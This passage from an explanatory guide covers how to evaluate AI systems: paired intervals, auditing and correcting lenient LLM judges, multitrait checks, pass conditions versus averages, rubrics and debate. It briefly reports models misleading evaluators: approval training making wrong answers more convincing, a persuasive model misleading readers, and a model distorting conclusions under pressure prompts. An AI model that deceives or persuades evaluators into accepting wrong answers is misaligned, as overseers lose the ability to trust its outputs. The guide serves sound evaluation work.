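With l = 24, g = 6 and n = 200, the change is −9 points and the margin is 5.2. The 95% interval is therefore a fall of about 4 to 14 points, which is entirely beyond the three-point limit.

An analyst who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would get a margin of 9.1 points and couldn't rule out that the systems were equal. Pairing removes the variation caused by some questions being hard for both systems. But the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so bringing it down to two points would take about 1,360 questions with the same rate of disagreement.

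For a score that isn't pass or fail, such as the share of true claims, the analyst takes the difference between the two scores on each question. The margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of these differences, divided by √n. These intervals account only for chance in the choice of questions, not for a faulty answer key, biased graders or a test that differs from what customers ask.

### Auditing a judge

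The company had an answer key for its main measure. Suppose instead that a model judge had to decide which answers were right. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of right answers it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it rejects, which equals 1 minus its false positive rate.

In a National University of Singapore study, *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues measured how often 14 models accepted valid feedback and rejected invalid feedback. Each model wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether the comments from all 14 were valid. Experts labelled every comment from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

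Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid and a judge that accepted every comment would have been right 92.5% of the time. The weakness also makes the models under test look more alike. The experts accepted 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's comments and 86.5% of GPT-4's. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be expected to accept 95.0% and 93.2%, shrinking the gap from about nine points to less than two.

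An evaluator who knows the error rates can undo this compression. The formula for measured success under faulty tests also holds for a judge, and solving it for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. With a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, the denominator is 0.21. An observed rate of 90% implies a true rate of 0.15/0.21, or 71%, and an observed rate of 85% implies 0.10/0.21, or 48%. Such a judge would accept 75% of the answers even if all were wrong, so true rates from 0% to 100% correspond to observed rates from 75% to 96%.

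*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a group of answers labelled by both people and the judge. The people shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. The set needs enough wrong answers, because small errors in the estimated specificity have large effects.

| Observed rate | True rate if specificity is 20% | If 25% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
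| 90% | 63% | 71% | 77% |
| 85% | 31% | 48% | 58% |

With 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, an estimated specificity of 25% has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points, so all three columns are plausible.

The correction removes a bias, but it magnifies chance errors too, because a judge this lenient provides little information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of the denominator. With a denominator of 0.21, every margin of error becomes almost five times as wide. An observed rate of 90% on 200 answers has a margin of about 4 points, so the corrected rate of 71% has a margin of about 20, even if the error rates are known exactly.

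### When the judge's errors favour one system

The same formula can also leave the worse system ranked first. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of each system's correct answers. It rejects 90% of A's wrong answers but only 60% of B's, because B's technical style makes errors harder to see.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 73% | 64% |
| Observed by the judge | 72% | 75% |
| Corrected with a shared specificity of 75% | 67% | 72% |
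| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 73% | 64% |

Applying the same correction to two systems can't change their order, because a higher observed rate always gives a higher corrected rate (as long as the denominator is positive). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that comparisons can be reversed when systems share a calibration, which assumes equal error rates. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained, so that assumption is weakest where one system has had more training on approval. The company therefore needs a calibration sample from each system.

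Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge. Rejecting a comment when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. After the researchers repaired missing labels, this rule estimated each system's share of valid comments to within 2.8 percentage points. Choosing the threshold of four also required human labels.

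A regression that used expert labels for five systems to estimate all the judges' error rates together reduced the error on the sixth system to 1.2 points. Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement, but the real advantage is probably smaller, because 1.2 is an average over trials that each held out one system, while 2.8 is the worst error among six systems. The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer one needs its own audit.

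Agreement between judges can't replace the audit. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), answering any question about the judge itself requires verified labels or varied phrasings of its instructions. Internal-consistency statistics also depend on which answers the judge scored.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds a test with edited answers. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the meaning, and change it when a small edit alters the property being judged. The company can test both conditions with the rewritten answers and planted errors it already has. Testing only the first condition would favour a judge that gives every answer the same mark.

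### Checking that the labels measure different things

If a judge likes an answer, it may mark the reasoning valid and the writing clear for that reason, so a table with six columns of labels may record only one opinion. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for this problem, which measures several traits by several methods and compares the correlations. Measurements of one trait by two methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of two traits by one method.

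Suppose that an expert and a model both score 100 answers for validity and for clarity, with these correlations:

| | Validity, by model | Clarity, by expert | Clarity, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, by expert | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Validity, by model | | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Clarity, by expert | | | 0.60 |

The model's validity scores correlate at 0.45 with the expert's, but at 0.70 with its own clarity scores. They fail the test, and the company shouldn't report them as a measure of reasoning. Some correlation between validity and clarity is expected, since sound arguments may be easier to follow, but it is only 0.25 in the expert's scores. The two methods must also be able to make different mistakes, because two models from the same family could agree closely as a result of a shared bias.

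*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the test to measures of six personality traits in simulated users. Two methods for the same trait agreed better than chance in 99% of 360 tests. They agreed more closely than different traits measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and more closely than different traits measured by the same method in 71%. Only 68% of tests met all three criteria. Checking only the first criterion would have missed nearly all of the failures, because just 1% of tests failed it.

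Methods can also fail to agree at all. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire designed for language models, and the models' descriptions of themselves didn't predict their behavior. Asking a model how careful or wordy it is therefore doesn't replace measuring those traits in its answers.

### Factual and tonal shifts

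An experiment on statistical reports shows why separate labels are useful and how they can go wrong. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave an unnamed model summaries of four invented studies. One had a real effect, one had an apparent effect that another variable explained, one had convincingly found no effect, and one was too small to settle the question. Four prompts asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a brutally critical one or the strongest case for a meaningful result. Running each combination 30 times produced 480 reports. A model judge, which saw the correct interpretation, then labelled whether each report's factual conclusion was wrong and whether only its tone had shifted.

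| Study and prompt | Factual shift | "Tone-only" shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect, neutral | 0% | 0% |
| Real effect, brutally critical | 97% | 100% |
| Apparent effect, brutally critical | 0% | 83% |
| No effect, strongest case | 0% | 90% |
| Study too small, strongest case | 100% | 97% |
| Study too small, brutally critical | 70% | 100% |

The third and fourth rows show why two labels are needed. In most of these reports, the model changed its tone but kept the right conclusion, and a single "distorted" label would have grouped them with reports where it got the result wrong. The errors in the last two rows may be unexpected. In most of the reports making the strongest case for the small study, for example, the model claimed too confidently that there was no effect, rather than claiming that there was one.

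The second row shows a fault in the labels. The judge's instructions limit "tone-only" to reports whose conclusion is right, but they also allow the judge to give both labels. The judge gave both to at least 97% of the reports in that row, so "tone-only" means something closer to "the tone shifted". Asking two independent questions would avoid the overlap: "Is the conclusion correct?" and "Is the language more positive or negative than the evidence warrants?"

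Balani and Panda also overstate two results in their summary. They say that another variable behind the effect blocked both kinds of shift almost entirely under every prompt, which contradicts the 83%. They also say that factual errors are concentrated in two cells. These contain about 59 of the 88 errors, but another 21 come from the brutally critical reading of the small study. The experiment had no human labels to check the judge against, so it is more useful as an example of how to separate the outcomes than as a measure of how often they occur.

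### Averages and pass conditions

Some readers will want one number from the joint table. A weighted average lets a strength in one property make up for a weakness in another. Averaging success and original-style preference equally gives A 55 and B 63.5, so B wins. A *pass condition* counts an answer only if it meets every requirement. Requiring a correct result and valid steps throughout gives A 62% and B 49%, so A wins.

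Published averages depend on their weights in the same way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. Using figures from early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 10.4 points for this part of the index and Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4. If all 15% went to accuracy, Carbon would get 8.9 and Fable 10.2.

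Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, set a strict pass condition for its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), giving a system credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains that a memo that catches eight of ten material risks in a deal isn't 80% useful, because the two it misses could ruin the transaction.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* runs 120 private tasks of this kind. It also checks the finished work against the source documents and gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The table shows four systems at their highest settings in early December 2026.

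| System | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |

Muse Spark meets the most criteria and has the lowest score. Its frequent hallucinations probably explain much of this, but the published figures don't show what it would have scored without the second condition.

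Requiring work to meet every criterion also magnifies grading errors. One LAB task described by LawNext has 57 criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that work has met, and these errors are independent, flawless work passes all 57 only about 56% of the time (0.99<sup>57</sup>). Artificial Analysis uses three judges and also reports how often systems miss at most one or two criteria, which helps readers tell a near miss from a bad failure.

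An answer should fail outright if it has a fault that no other merit can offset, such as an invented legal citation. Averaging works for qualities that users would trade against each other. Evaluators have to decide which rule applies to each property before they see the scores, and they should still report each property's score separately for readers who disagree with their choice.

### Questions without an answer key

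Many requests have several acceptable answers, so evaluators usually replace the answer key with a rubric written by experts. Harvey's rubrics specify the format, facts and analysis that the work must contain. The law firm Allens had senior lawyers mark answers separately for substance, citations and clarity. A 5 for substance meant the answer was accurate and covered all material issues, and a 2 meant it was generally accurate but had a number of errors. These descriptions give markers a common scale, though "a number of errors" still leaves room for judgment.

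A rubric is of limited use if the judge can't see the evidence needed to apply it. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an answer. A judge shown only this reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When also shown the passages, the judge identified one that gave a range of prices per square foot.

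On a collection of claims with known errors, giving three judges the source documents raised their *balanced accuracy* from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. This measure is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but the best judge without the source did worse than the weakest one with it. When given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% of the errors they had found with the full text.

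Giving a judge more material can also make its judgments worse. Kumar and colleagues found that adding a correct reference summary alongside a news article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, possibly because an article has many acceptable summaries and a judge may mistake a difference from the reference for an error. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. The researchers work for a company, Hosho. Most of their theory's quantitative predictions failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than their explanation.

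Some evaluators deliberately limit what the judge sees. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, the judges who apply the rubric don't receive the source files and are instructed not to fail a criterion because they can't check a citation. Work could therefore pass with well-formed citations to documents that don't support its claims. LAB-AA addresses this problem by comparing the work with the source documents.

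Another option is *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and can attack each other's claims before a judge decides. This should help because a judge can often confirm an error that someone has pointed out but couldn't have found it alone. *CARE* (2026) cites a study by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which dialogue with a more persuasive model led to more truthful verdicts. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a persuasive model arguing alone misled its readers, so the benefit may come from having an opponent. Debate won't expose an error that both models share. An evaluator can first test it on questions with an answer key by comparing the judge's false positive rate with and without debate.

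For matters of taste, an evaluator may want only agreement with people. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) cites several studies in which strong judges matched human consensus at least as well as individual people did. But agreement on preferences doesn't show that a judge can recognise a true answer. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons.

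### Clarity as a separate merit

Clarity is part of an answer's quality, and it should be measured separately from correctness. A customer who misunderstands a correct answer may still sign the wrong loan, and a comparison that removes every difference in presentation would not measure that effect.

The company measured clarity on the 122 questions that both systems had solved. It gave readers one minute with an answer in its original style, then asked them to state the payment and the assumptions behind it. They succeeded with 88% of B's answers and 71% of A's. Restricting the test to right answers matters because clarity makes a wrong answer more harmful. Testing understanding also matters, since readers may enjoy headings and tables that don't help them.

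This result suggests a third choice, which is to keep A and lay out its answers like B's. The company would then have to repeat the clarity test and check that the new layout hadn't changed any results.

Evaluators have begun to measure how models communicate separately from whether they are correct. AA-PersonalityBench, described in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, combines 30 judged traits into 8 indexes and adds 21 measured characteristics. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides software that measures such traits in models' answers and shows which ones people favor in a set of preference data. Neither can establish whether a trait is good for a given reader; for example, a blunt tone that suits an engineer may upset a patient.

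AA-Briefcase scores task success, analysis and presentation separately but then combines them into an overall rating. A buyer who will rewrite the documents anyway should look at the task success and analysis scores and ignore the overall rating.

For some requests, clarity is part of success. If a customer asks for an explanation that a ten-year-old could follow, an accurate answer full of technical terms doesn't meet the request. The rubric for success should then include a test of whether children of that age understand the answer.
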